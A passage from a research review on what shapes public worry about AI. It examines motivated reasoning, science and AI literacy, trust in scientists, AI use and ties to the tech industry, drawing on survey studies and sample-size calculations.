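All of this evidence comes from opinion surveys. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, instead gave people a version of the task from Kahan's skin-cream and gun-control experiment. They ran two studies in Germany, with 1,692 and 2,464 participants. They compared the use of AI to issue parking permits, drive cars, and predict whether prisoners will commit another serious crime after release.

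The version about cars used the skin-cream numbers but replaced patients with test drives and worse rashes with dangerous faults. Some participants read that one kind of car was conventional and the other drove itself. Others saw the same numbers for "Automobile A" and "Automobile B", which showed how well people read the table when it didn't involve AI.

Beforehand, participants had answered questions about their feelings toward AI and whether the government should regulate it more strictly. In the parking study, people whose feelings strongly favored the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to find it than people who saw neutral labels. Those whose feelings were strongly against it were more than 20 points less likely. The results for cars were similar. For predictions about prisoners, people were less accurate when the correct answer was unwelcome, but no more accurate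 when it was welcome.

Views on regulation, the more political of the two measures, had a clear effect only in the prisoner task, where accuracy fell by up to 15 points when the answer was unwelcome. Hemesath and Tepe point out that in earlier research, political ideology explained little of people's views on how governments should regulate AI. Political loyalty is therefore unlikely to explain most of the bias, and the results fit better with the rival explanation, prior beliefs.

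Hemesath and Tepe adjusted for education, age and gender but did not measure numeracy, which is the study's main weakness as a test of amplification. Better-educated participants read the tables more accurately, but the bias did not vary substantially with education or political ideology. Stagnaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States.

Hemesath and Tepe warn that their samples were too small to compare subgroups reliably. The parking task may also have been poorly suited to detecting an effect of skill. Participants chose between two answers and were right 52% of the time when the table mentioned AI, hardly better than guessing. Reading a table of fault rates correctly is also different from judging how dangerous AI is, since a person could read the table perfectly and still expect a catastrophe.

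### Why education is a weak stand-in

Most of these studies had data only on education, which is an imperfect measure of science literacy. A degree might be in history or accounting. Many people without degrees would do well on a science literacy test, and some graduates would do badly.

Drummond and Fischhoff's results show that whether a study finds a widening divide can depend on the measure it uses. If they had measured only general education, they would have missed the widening political gap on climate change, the best-known case of amplification. Kotz and colleagues had data only on university education, so they may have missed a similar effect.

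The size of the problem depends on how closely education tracks literacy. Suppose that the two have a correlation of 0.4, an invented figure, and that only literacy affects the gap. In the earlier equation, a researcher who puts education in the place of S will then find an interaction of about

0.4 × b3

or less than half the true one. An effect that was already small becomes very hard to see.

Using education as a proxy for science literacy could also suggest a polarizing effect that doesn't exist. Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats work in occupations more exposed to AI, and exposure could change what people think of the technology. If a future survey finds the parties further apart among graduates, the cause could be their work or the news they follow rather than their grasp of science. To tell, researchers would need to measure science literacy directly and account for these other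 differences.

### How large a survey would have to be

A proper test also needs far more people than most polls include. In the 2012 climate survey, the two worldview groups' correlations between test scores and concern, +0.08 and -0.12, differed by 0.20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d between two such small correlations, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each group:

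n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the significance level, and 0.84, which sets the 80% chance. For the climate result, the formula gives

n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.20)² = 392

or about 390 people per group. If each of the two groups made up a quarter of the sample, Kahan and colleagues had about 385 in each. Their survey was therefore about the smallest that could be expected to find the effect, which fits with how narrowly it reached significance.

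The effect for AI is probably smaller, if it exists. The 16-point party gap over jobs in the summer of 2026 was about a quarter of the 60-point gap on climate change in Kahan's 2014 survey. If amplification is smaller in the same proportion, the correlations might be +0.02 and -0.03, a difference of 0.05. Because the formula squares the difference, dividing it by four multiplies the required sample by sixteen:

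n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.05)² = 6,272

That is about 6,300 people per group. Comparing Democrats with Republicans would take about 12,600 people, not counting independents. Comparing two worldview groups that each make up a quarter of the population would take a sample of about 25,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because a model that uses everyone's exact worldview score, as Kahan's did, has more statistical power with the same number of people.

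If the Taiwanese study had split its 502 participants into two equal political camps, it would have had about a 60% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one for climate change. Pew's sample was ten times as large, but weighting it to match the population reduced its precision to that of about 3,900 people, or fewer than 2,000 per party. If education replaces a science test, and the two have the invented correlation of 0.4, the climate-sized difference shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08, and detecting it would take 2,450 people per party. Even the best of these datasets would probably have been too small to detect a weaker effect.

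A poll of 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans would detect a difference of 0.05 between the two correlations only about one time in eight, so failing to find a difference would be very weak evidence that none exists. In a poll that size, the difference must be at least 0.12 to be statistically significant, so any significant result would make a true difference of 0.05 look more than twice as large as it is.

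## Trust in scientists and beliefs about AI risk

Even people who do well on science tests can't check most of what experts tell them about AI, so people's beliefs may depend more on whom they trust than on what they know. Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*, surveyed 981 US adults and found that trust predicted opinions of AI better than media use or knowledge did. Surveys so far don't show that people who trust scientists take warnings about AI more seriously. Americans who think well of science expect more benefit from AI and are either slightly less worried about it than other people or about as worried.

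### Why trust could raise or lower concern

The public mostly hears warnings from climate scientists, who did not build the cars and power stations that warm the planet, so anyone who trusts them has a reason to worry. AI researchers both build AI and warn about it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, warned, as lead author of a 2024 article in *Science*, of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Someone who trusts AI researchers might believe such warnings, or might trust the researchers to build AI safely.

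A simple equation shows how the same trust can have opposite effects:

Link between trust and concern = k × (W - P)

Here k is how strongly people respond to sources they trust, W is the share of those sources' messages that warn, and P is the share that promise benefits or reassure. If k is 0.5 and 90% of what people hear from climate scientists is warnings, and the rest is reassurance or promised benefits, each extra point of trust goes with 0.5 × (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.4 points more concern. If only 40% of what people hear from AI researchers is warnings, the link is 0.5 × (0.4 - 0.6) = -0.1, so people who trust them more worry slightly less. These numbers are invented. The equation also implies that the link will differ between people who hear different mixes of messages, so an average near zero could hide strong effects of trust, as it can with knowledge.

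Politics could also raise or lower trust in scientists. *A four-level model of political polarization over science* distinguishes "impact science", which studies the harm that industry and technology do, from "production science", which develops new technology. Conservatives tend to have less trust in impact science, and liberals in production science. AI research includes both, so conservatives might distrust the researchers who warn about AI while liberals distrust the ones who build it.

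### Science, scientists and companies

A person can trust science as an institution without trusting every group of scientists. *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* distinguishes between trust in scientists, in scientific methods and in scientific institutions. Trust also depends on who funds the scientists. According to *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, people view publicly funded scientists more favorably than privately funded ones.

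Many leading AI researchers work for companies, so they might benefit from the public's trust in scientists or suffer from its distrust of business. In February 2025, 70% of Americans trusted scientists at least a moderate amount to act in the best interest of people like them, but only 30% trusted business leaders that much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026). Some surveys, such as *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), measure trust in AI companies, in the government and in AI itself separately.

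Trust in AI also differs from trust in scientists, although people who have one tend to have the other. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, surveyed 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in the United Kingdom in November 2024. On scales from 1 to 7, each extra point of trust in university scientists was associated with more trust in AI, by about 0.25 points in Japan and 0.09 in the United Kingdom, after controlling for people's optimism about AI and fear of it.

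The national averages show the opposite pattern. British participants trusted university scientists more than Japanese participants did (4.8 against 4.2) but trusted AI less (2.5 against 3.4).

### How Americans rate AI scientists

In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked Americans the same questions about climate science, AI science and science in general. They surveyed 1,538 people about climate science in November 2023, then surveyed 1,555 people in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025 about AI science and science in general.

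Their 13-item scale covers whether scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, whether they correct their mistakes, and whether their work benefits people. Each item gets a score from 1 to 5, and a higher score means a better opinion, so agreeing with a criticism lowers the score. One criticism, as worded in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Factors Assessing Science's Self-Presentation (FASS) survey questions*, is "Science creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones". The table shows average scores on five items, and the last row averages all 13.

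| | Climate science, 2023 | Science in general, 2025 | AI science, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists are competent | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3.65 |
| Scientists are trustworthy | 3.62 | 3.56 | 2.97 |
| Scientists share my values | 3.31 | 3.19 | 2.67 |
| Creates unintended consequences (low score = more agreement) | 2.99 | 2.85 | 2.33 |
| Has benefited the country | 3.50 | 3.87 | 3.37 |
| All 13 items | 3.26 | 3.30 | 2.97 |

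Americans rated AI science significantly lower than both climate science and science in general, which did not differ significantly from each other. Opinions of AI science were no better in 2025 than in 2024, although many more people were using AI by then.

The low rating hardly depends on the item about unintended consequences, although Walter and colleagues say that this item drives it. The item received the lowest score of all, but without it the gap between AI and science in general shrinks only from 0.33 points to 0.31. The gap is larger on trustworthiness (0.59) than on unintended consequences (0.52), and much smaller on competence (0.26). Americans seem to think that AI scientists know what they are doing but are less sure of their honesty and values.

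The item on unintended consequences also mixes trust with perceived risk. Someone who admires AI researchers but expects their work to cause serious accidents should agree with the statement, which the scale counts as a lower opinion of AI science. In 2024, 59% of Americans agreed that AI scientists create unintended consequences and 9% disagreed, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perceptions of scientists' credibility slips*. For science in general, 35% agreed and 24% disagreed.

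Liberals had a better opinion than conservatives of all three kinds of science, but the size of the gap varied greatly. The table shows each gap on the 5-point scale and the share of the variation in opinion that political ideology explains.

| | Gap between liberals and conservatives | Variation explained by ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Climate science, 2023 | 1.32 | 31% |
| Science in general, 2024 | 0.85 | 20% |
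| Science in general, 2025 | 0.85 | 17% |
| AI science, 2024 | 0.48 | 7% |
| AI science, 2025 | 0.28 | 2% |

The political gap on climate science is almost five times the 2025 gap on AI science. The two figures are more than a year apart, but timing can't fully explain the difference, because the gap on science in general was three times the gap on AI measured in the same month. News habits also mattered less for AI. Together with ideology, they explained 49% of the variation in opinions of climate science and 7% for AI science in 2025. Walter concluded that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. The wider party gaps in worry about AI appeared in 2026, after these surveys.

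Support for federal research funding followed a similar pattern. Liberals were more willing to fund climate science and science in general, even after Walter and colleagues controlled for people's views of the scientists. Ideology had no such link with support for funding AI research. The best predictor of support for AI funding was whether people thought AI science had been beneficial, whereas for climate science it was whether they found the scientists credible.

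Walter and colleagues did not ask people how dangerous they think AI is, but their figures suggest a limit on how far trust could divide liberals and conservatives on the question. If each point of trust changed a person's concern by half a point, the political gap in trust would produce a gap in concern of 0.66 points for climate change (1.32 × 0.5) but only 0.14 for AI (0.28 × 0.5).

This calculation assumes that liberals and conservatives draw the same conclusion from trusting a scientist, and they may not. *In AI We Trust* (Yang and colleagues, 2023), a national survey, found that Americans who trusted the people and organizations managing AI to act responsibly supported AI more, partly because they saw less risk and more benefit in it. But the link between trust and support differed in strength or direction between liberals and conservatives. If trust makes one side less worried and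 the other more worried, their beliefs about AI risk could diverge even though both sides trust AI scientists equally.

### Regard for science in the Wisconsin survey

Eom and colleagues did ask about risk in their October 2025 survey of 2,519 participants. They sorted participants into three groups by what they call the cultural authority of science. This index combines trust in science as a source of knowledge, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology benefit society. The table shows the percentage of each group that chose one of the top two levels on a five-level scale.

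| | Low regard for science | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be risky for society | 52.9 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AI will be beneficial for society | 18.0 | 22.1 | 36.6 |

People with high regard for science were twice as likely as those with low regard to expect large benefits from AI, but only slightly less likely to expect large risks. If the three groups were about the same size, differences of less than 5 points could be due to chance. So the drop in perceived risk from low to moderate regard is probably real, but the rise from moderate to high may not be.

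The index overlaps with the question about AI's benefits, which partly explains the link between them. Someone who says that science and technology benefit society will probably say the same of AI. The index has no such overlap with the question about risk, so the small differences there are more informative.

One explanation is that regard for science has little to do with how risky people think AI is. Another is that it has two effects that cancel out, as the equation above allows. People who respect science may be more hopeful about new technology and also more inclined to listen when researchers say that AI is dangerous. The answers about risk hint slightly at this. Compared with people of moderate regard, those with high regard were less likely to choose the middle answer, more likely to call AI very risky, and more likely to call it not very risky or not risky at all (17.5% against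 14.4%). Researchers could test this explanation by asking people whether they have heard scientists warn about AI. If the two effects cancel out, high regard for science should go with more worry among people who have heard the warnings and less worry among people who haven't.

Some people expect both benefits and harm from AI. In the same survey, 69.5% of participants agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended consequences, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones. These figures add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of participants agreed with both.

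### Optimism about science and worry about AI

A survey from May 2024 found a clearer link between attitudes to science and worry about AI. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) asked 1,330 American adults to rate their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI on a 7-point scale, and averaged the ratings. They also asked whether people supported further development of AI, thought its benefits outweigh its risks, and expected its effects on areas such as jobs and health care to be positive.

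The table shows how each answer varied with trust in science, which Palm and colleagues also measured on a 7-point scale. The second column multiplies the difference per point by six to compare people at the two ends of the scale, assuming the difference is the same at every step.

| | One step more trust | Lowest to highest trust |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about AI | -0.17 | -1.0 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.22 | +1.3 |
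| Benefits outweigh risks | +0.22 | +1.3 |
| AI's effects will be positive | +0.23 | +1.4 |

All four links are statistically significant, even with controls for use of AI tools, attitudes to innovation and caution, education, party and several other traits. Party had no significant link with any of the four answers. So by this measure, people who trust science more are less worried about AI, and the one-point difference in concern between the extremes of trust is not trivial.

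The measure, however, is a single question that has little to do with whether scientists are honest or competent. Palm and colleagues asked whether science "enables us to overcome almost any problem" or "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones". The second option repeats almost word for word the criticism in Walter and colleagues' scale. A person could believe scientists are honest and careful and still think their discoveries cause new problems. Anyone who expects science to cause new problems will expect AI to cause some, so part of the link between the answers is almost true by definition. The question measures optimism about what science does, and the results are good evidence that people with this optimism worry less about AI.

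This may be why Palm and colleagues found a clearer link with worry than Eom and colleagues did. The Wisconsin index also includes trust in science as a source of knowledge and deference to scientists, which could make people more receptive to warnings and so offset the effect of optimism.

The kinds of danger people are asked about may matter too. Palm and colleagues asked about eight outcomes, including faked election photos, phone scams, job losses, robot caregivers and robots that become conscious. None was a catastrophe of the kind some AI researchers warn about. People who trust science might be relaxed about a robot that recommends cancer treatment and still take seriously Bengio's warnings about the loss of human control.

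### How far trust follows politics

In the United States, general trust in scientists is partly political, so liberals and conservatives may react differently to scientists' warnings about AI. But the link between politics and trust is far from universal. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people, who placed themselves on both a left-right and a liberal-conservative scale. Trust in scientists had no credible link to left-right position in 41 countries, and none to liberal-conservative position in 48.

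In the United States, trust in scientists was higher among people who called themselves liberal, but not among those who placed themselves on the left. In several countries in Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more than people on the left did. Cologna and colleagues suggest that what political leaders say about scientists may explain these differences better than people's own political values. If they are right, party leaders in the United States could make trust in AI scientists partisan by attacking or championing them.

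Cologna and colleagues asked about scientists as a whole rather than particular fields. Walter and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives differed three times as much over science in general as over AI science. A researcher who used general trust to predict how each group would receive a warning from AI scientists would therefore probably overestimate the divide.

*Political polarization of trust in science* argues that liberals' growing trust in science is as political as conservatives' declining trust, and that neither reflects how trustworthy science is.

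### Whether trust or belief comes first

All these surveys compare different people at one moment, so they can't show that trust in scientists causes trust in AI, as Pickering and colleagues acknowledge. People might instead form a view of AI first and then trust the scientists who agree with them. Just as Ann and Bob judged a study by their prior beliefs about guns, someone already confident that AI is safe has a reason to doubt a scientist who calls it dangerous.

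There is experimental evidence that trust in scientists depends on which political side they seem to support. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* tested how people responded to learning that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement rated US scientists in general as less well informed and less impartial than other Trump supporters did. The effects were small but statistically significant. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed.

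Because the researcher randomly chose who learned of the endorsement, learning of it must have caused the drop in trust. But an endorsement is much more overtly political than a warning about a technology, so the experiment does not show that people lose trust in a scientist who disagrees with them about AI. More direct evidence comes from experiments that vary what an expert says about a risk.

Trust in scientists and beliefs about AI could also be linked without either causing the other, because people who are optimistic about technology in general may think well of both scientists and AI. Pickering and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. In the United Kingdom, the link between trust in university scientists and trust in AI fell from 0.13 to 0.10 when they accounted for optimism about AI. But trusting scientists may itself make people more optimistic about AI, in which case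 accounting for that optimism hides part of trust's effect.

Political gaps in Americans' opinion of AI science and worry about AI have both narrowed since 2023. Conservatives rated AI science 0.48 points lower than liberals did in February 2024 and 0.28 points lower a year later. Over roughly the same period, Republicans went from more worried about AI than Democrats to equally worried. Perhaps conservatives who warmed to AI also warmed to the people who build it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the change in ratings of AI science could be due to chance and the figures on worry come from different surveys.

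The next surveys could test whether Americans judge AI scientists mainly by what they think of AI. By the summer of 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans on several questions about AI. If Americans do judge the scientists this way, liberals' opinion of them should now be falling, perhaps below that of conservatives. If liberals are more worried because they trust the scientists who issue warnings, their opinion should be holding steady or rising. Researchers would learn most by asking the same people about both trust and worry at least twice, to see whether earlier trust predicts a change in worry or earlier worry predicts a change in trust.

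## Technical knowledge, AI use and attachment to the technology industry

Trust in scientists matters most to people who have little other basis for judging AI. Programmers and people who use chatbots all day have experience of their own, but knowing how AI works is different from using it. A person can use AI every day without understanding it, and someone who does understand it may refuse to use it. The table separates four traits and gives reasons why each could make people more or less worried.

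| | Could lower worry | Could raise worry |
|---|---|---|
| Tested AI literacy | AI seems less mysterious | People learn how AI fails |
| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Confident people feel in control | People who follow the subject hear more warnings |
| Frequent use | AI becomes familiar and helpful | People see its mistakes, or its growing abilities, for themselves |
| Liking for the technology industry, or a job in it | Income, friendships and pride depend on AI's success | Insiders see problems that outsiders miss |

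People who score well on AI quizzes are slightly less afraid of AI but less keen to use it. Heavy users and people in computing expect more benefit from it, but most heavy users want more regulation.

### What people know about AI

The most detailed research on AI literacy comes from marketing. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) ran seven studies of how inclined people are to use AI. They measured AI literacy in some studies with their own 25-question test on where AI is used, how it works and what the law requires, and in others with 17 questions written by two chatbots.

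People who knew more about AI tended to want it less. In one poll of 301 people, 64% predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives of a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers with high AI literacy. The published test statistics imply the correlations in this table.

| Participants | What the researchers asked | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Would you use a chatbot for writing assignments? | -0.23 |
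| 401 online workers | How often have you used AI tools in the past six months? | -0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | Do you prefer AI or a human for five tasks? | -0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | How do you feel about AI products in general? | -0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Do you prefer AI or a human for 26 tasks? | -0.19 |

Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries and found that people were more receptive to AI where AI literacy was lower. This evidence is weaker because they measured each country's AI literacy with an index of AI jobs, coursework and programming activity, which is a poor measure of what ordinary citizens know.

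Their explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't understand it. Someone who doesn't know how a program predicts whether a joke is funny may imagine that it has a sense of humor and be amazed, while someone who knows that it matches patterns in data will be less impressed. Participants with lower scores agreed more strongly with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and reported more awe. Statistically, these feelings accounted for at least part of the link between low literacy and interest in AI.

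The last of the seven studies supports this explanation. Some of its 1,006 participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, and the rest considered tasks that don't. Each extra correct answer on the quiz was associated with a preference for AI that was 0.12 points lower for the first kind of task and 0.08 points higher for the second. So people who know more about AI aren't less keen on it for every task. But the researchers varied the tasks and not the participants' knowledge, so the study can't show whether a course on AI would make a particular person less keen on it.

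### Wanting AI and fearing it

Tully and colleagues found that people who scored higher on understanding of AI were less afraid of it (a correlation of -0.11), although the results above could easily be taken to mean the opposite. They asked the 1,000 online participants how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make humans obsolete, make people lose their humanity, or make them lose the ability to connect with each other.

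On the 7-point scales the researchers used, the coefficients imply these differences between a person with 15 correct answers out of 17 and a person with 10:

Interest in AI products: 5 × -0.04 = -0.20

Fear of AI: 5 × -0.09 = -0.45

The people who knew least were, on average, both more enthusiastic about AI and more afraid of it. These attitudes are compatible. A student deciding whether to have a chatbot write her essay is thinking about the essay. She may believe that AI will one day escape human control and still use it, since abstaining wouldn't prevent that. Another student may refuse because he likes writing, without considering catastrophe at all. Awe can also accompany fear, because a technology that seems magical may also seem hard to control.

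The link between literacy and fear is small, and it may not be specific to knowledge of AI. In the study of 401 online workers, AI literacy correlated at 0.51 with general knowledge of history, biology, geography and literature. Tully and colleagues didn't test general knowledge in the study that measured fear, so people with more general knowledge may fear AI less regardless of how much they know about it. The fear scale also combines concerns about AI turning on humanity with concerns about human relationships.

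In the Taiwanese survey, quiz scores had no significant link with perceived risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in AI. Overall, the evidence doesn't support a strong effect of AI literacy on fear in either direction.

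### How well people think they understand AI

Many surveys ask people to rate their own knowledge instead of testing it. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 German adults about 71 things that AI might do within ten years, from improving our health to destroying humanity. Each participant rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk and benefit. The researchers also used a scale designed for medical students to measure "AI readiness", which is how well people think they understand AI and can work with it.

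| | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|
| AI readiness | -0.18 | +0.27 |
| Technology readiness | -0.15 | +0.23 |

Technology readiness is a person's willingness to adopt new technology of any kind. Its correlations are nearly the same as those for AI readiness, so the AI readiness scale may measure a liking for technology as much as knowledge.

Both these results and those of Tully and colleagues show that people with more knowledge are slightly less apprehensive about AI. The results differ on AI's appeal, since confident Germans were more positive about AI while high-scoring Americans were less inclined to use it. This may be because the Germans rated their own knowledge, whereas the Americans were tested. In Tully and colleagues' study of past use, people used AI more if they scored higher on technology readiness but less if they scored higher on the AI quiz. A self-rating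 that combines enthusiasm with knowledge could therefore be associated with a favorable opinion of AI even if knowledge alone is not.

### People who use AI often

In its survey of June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center grouped participants by how often they had used AI in the past month. Non-users hadn't used it, light users had used it a few times at most, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day. The table shows the percentage of each group who gave the more worried or critical answer.

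| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| Its impact on education will be negative | 49 | 42 | 31 |
| Its impact on children's safety online will be negative | 66 | 63 | 55 |
| Its impact on jobs will be negative | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Its impact on privacy and data security will be negative | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 71 | 70 | 63 |

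Heavy users were far less pessimistic than non-users about AI's overall effect on the country, but just as worried about jobs and privacy. They were also nearly as likely to want more regulation, and the 8-point difference could be due to chance.

People who are excited about AI have more reason to try it than people who expect it to do harm, so the 25-point gap on AI's overall impact doesn't show that using AI makes people optimistic. Age is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because adults under 30 used AI more than adults over 65 but were more pessimistic about it (47% against 30%).

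Annenberg's two 2026 surveys provide slight evidence of this self-selection. Between the spring and the summer, the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Over the same period, the share who were negative about AI's impact on the country rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users, but changed little in the whole sample (42% to 39%).

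This could happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that a group of 100 people includes 80 AI users, 32 of them pessimists, and 20 non-users, 10 of them pessimists. Then five of the pessimistic users stop using AI.

| | Pessimists before | Pessimists after |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 32 of 80 (40%) | 27 of 75 (36%) |
| Non-users | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Everyone | 42 of 100 (42%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

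The gap between users and non-users grows from 10 points to 24, although nobody changes their opinion. The real changes within each group are small enough to be due to chance, but Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people both times and could check whether those who were pessimistic in the spring were more likely to have stopped using AI by the summer. To measure the effect of use itself, researchers could give a free subscription to a random half of a group of non-users and question everyone again a few months later.

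### Computing students and AI researchers

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 425 students as well as the public. The students had just finished a graduate AI course in an online master's program at Georgia Tech. Most had jobs in computing, though only 12% worked directly in AI. The table shows how much higher the students' average answers were than the public's, on 5-point scales.

| | Students minus public |
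|---|---|
| I will benefit from AI | +1.04 |
| Society will benefit from AI | +0.82 |
| AI should be used | +1.17 |
| AI should be carefully managed | +0.28 |
| The government should regulate AI | +0.02 (not significant) |

These large differences in enthusiasm did not come with less support for regulation. But they can't be attributed to technical knowledge or a job in computing, because the students also differed from the public in almost every other way. They were younger, richer and more liberal, and 81% were men. They were also more egalitarian and less skeptical of technology, both of which were associated with support for AI among the public. But they were less individualistic and less averse to risk, which were associated with less support. The sample of students was too small for O'Shaughnessy and colleagues to fit their full statistical model to it, so they could not separate these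 influences.

Brauner and colleagues asked about risk directly, putting the same 71 statements to 119 academics who work on AI, mostly in Germany, and to the 1,100 members of the public. On a scale from -100 to +100, the academics rated the risk at 19 on average and the public at 35. The table shows some of the individual statements.

| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood: academics | Likelihood: public | Risk: academics | Risk: public |
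|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | -76 | -20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | -24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 | 58 | 47 |
| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |

The academics thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity or escape control, but they rated social division and the loss of privacy as riskier. Each person saw only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 academics rated each one (119 × 15 / 71 ≈ 25). The gaps in likelihood in the top two rows are too large to be due to chance, but the differences in risk on single statements could be.

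As perceived risk rose, the public's overall opinion of AI fell nearly twice as much as the academics' did. Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may lead people to give its risks less weight. Some of the difference could instead come from age and sex, because the academics were typically about 15 years younger and 78% were men. Older Germans saw more risk in AI, and the comparison did not adjust for age. The public survey also dates from 2024 or earlier, before much of the recent progress in AI, so neither group's forecasts are a good guide to what it thinks now.

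Academics who study AI may have no particular attachment to the companies that sell it, so the survey is better evidence about expertise than about attachment to the industry.

### Trust in technology firms and support for regulation

A person can also feel attached to the technology industry without working in it. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how much confidence people had in technology companies. They also asked three factual questions, such as which of several companies works on AI, and about 23% of participants got all three right.

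Among those who did, agreement that AI requires regulation was 0.26 points higher on a 7-point scale. The analysis controlled for how risky people thought AI was, so this difference is between people who saw the same amount of risk. This suggests that knowledge can raise support for regulation without raising fear. Neither trust in technology firms nor left-right ideology was significantly linked to support for regulation.

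In an experiment, participants also chose between pairs of invented proposals. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. A proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. People who answered all three factual questions correctly preferred safety about as strongly as everyone else, but had a stronger preference for governments writing the rules. People who trusted technology firms had a weaker preference for governments, but still slightly preferred them to the firms.

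Social position mattered more. People with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs had a preference for safety 8.5 points weaker than people with none of these. Lundgren and Tallberg say this contrast fits other research, and cite Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of AI experts with the American public. Knowledgeable people did not share the weaker preference for safety, so something other than knowledge probably explains it. Well-paid professionals may expect to gain more from innovation.

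### Whether these traits divide the parties further

All these results are main effects, so they don't show whether technical knowledge, AI use or a career in computing widens the gap between political sides.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues came closest to testing for an interaction when they checked whether values had the same links with support for AI among the computing students as among the public. The links were mostly the same, and in both groups individualists tended to be more supportive and techno-skeptics less so. If technical training widened the divide between people with different values, these links should have been stronger among the students. This is modest evidence against amplification, because the analysis was exploratory, the student sample was small, and the question was whether AI should be used rather than how dangerous it is.

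Democrats use AI about as much as Republicans, so lower use can't explain why they are more worried about it. In Annenberg's figures for the summer of 2026, 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were heavy users, and 20% and 19% were non-users. But the published tables don't break down opinions by party and use together, so they can't show whether the party gap is wider among heavy users. For example, the 5-point gap on AI's overall impact could be 15 points among heavy users, who are about a third of each party, and zero among everyone else (0.34 × 15 = 5). With fewer than 500 heavy users in the sample, the margin of error on the party gap among them would be about 12 points, so Annenberg could detect a 15-point gap but not a much smaller one.

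Other researchers could run the test on data they already have. Tully and colleagues recorded the political ideology and AI literacy of their 1,099 online workers, though their survey asked about using AI rather than fearing it. Lundgren and Tallberg measured perceived risk, ideology and knowledge for every participant. Their ideology questions concern economic equality and the role of the state, so they could test for a left-right gap but not one between cultural worldviews. Their measure of knowledge is also crude, consisting of three factual questions.

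### Whether the industry is a group identity of its own

People who build AI could be a group of the kind Kahan describes, with its own beliefs to defend. An engineer whose colleagues all believe AI will do enormous good might find it awkward to call the technology dangerous, whatever her politics. If so, her technical skill might help her find flaws in arguments that AI is dangerous.

Some researchers have suggested that AI developers convince themselves that their work is good for society. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. The students were much more positive than the public about self-driving cars and the automation of labor, both of which offer large commercial opportunities. But they were slightly less likely than the public to think that recommendation systems, which choose what people see online, benefit society. Those systems are also a big business, so loyalty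 to the industry should have made the students defend them. The students were also wary of autonomous weapons and supported government regulation of them much more than the public did. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues think that the students' background and values explain their opinions better than their profession does, but they expect that other kinds of AI experts might give different results. Employees of a leading AI company, for instance, have much more at stake than programmers at a bank.

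Even if such employees did play down the dangers, they might do so because of money rather than identity. An AI engineer who concludes that the technology is too dangerous to build may feel obliged to give up a large salary, which is a strong motive to conclude otherwise, even for someone who doesn't care what colleagues think.

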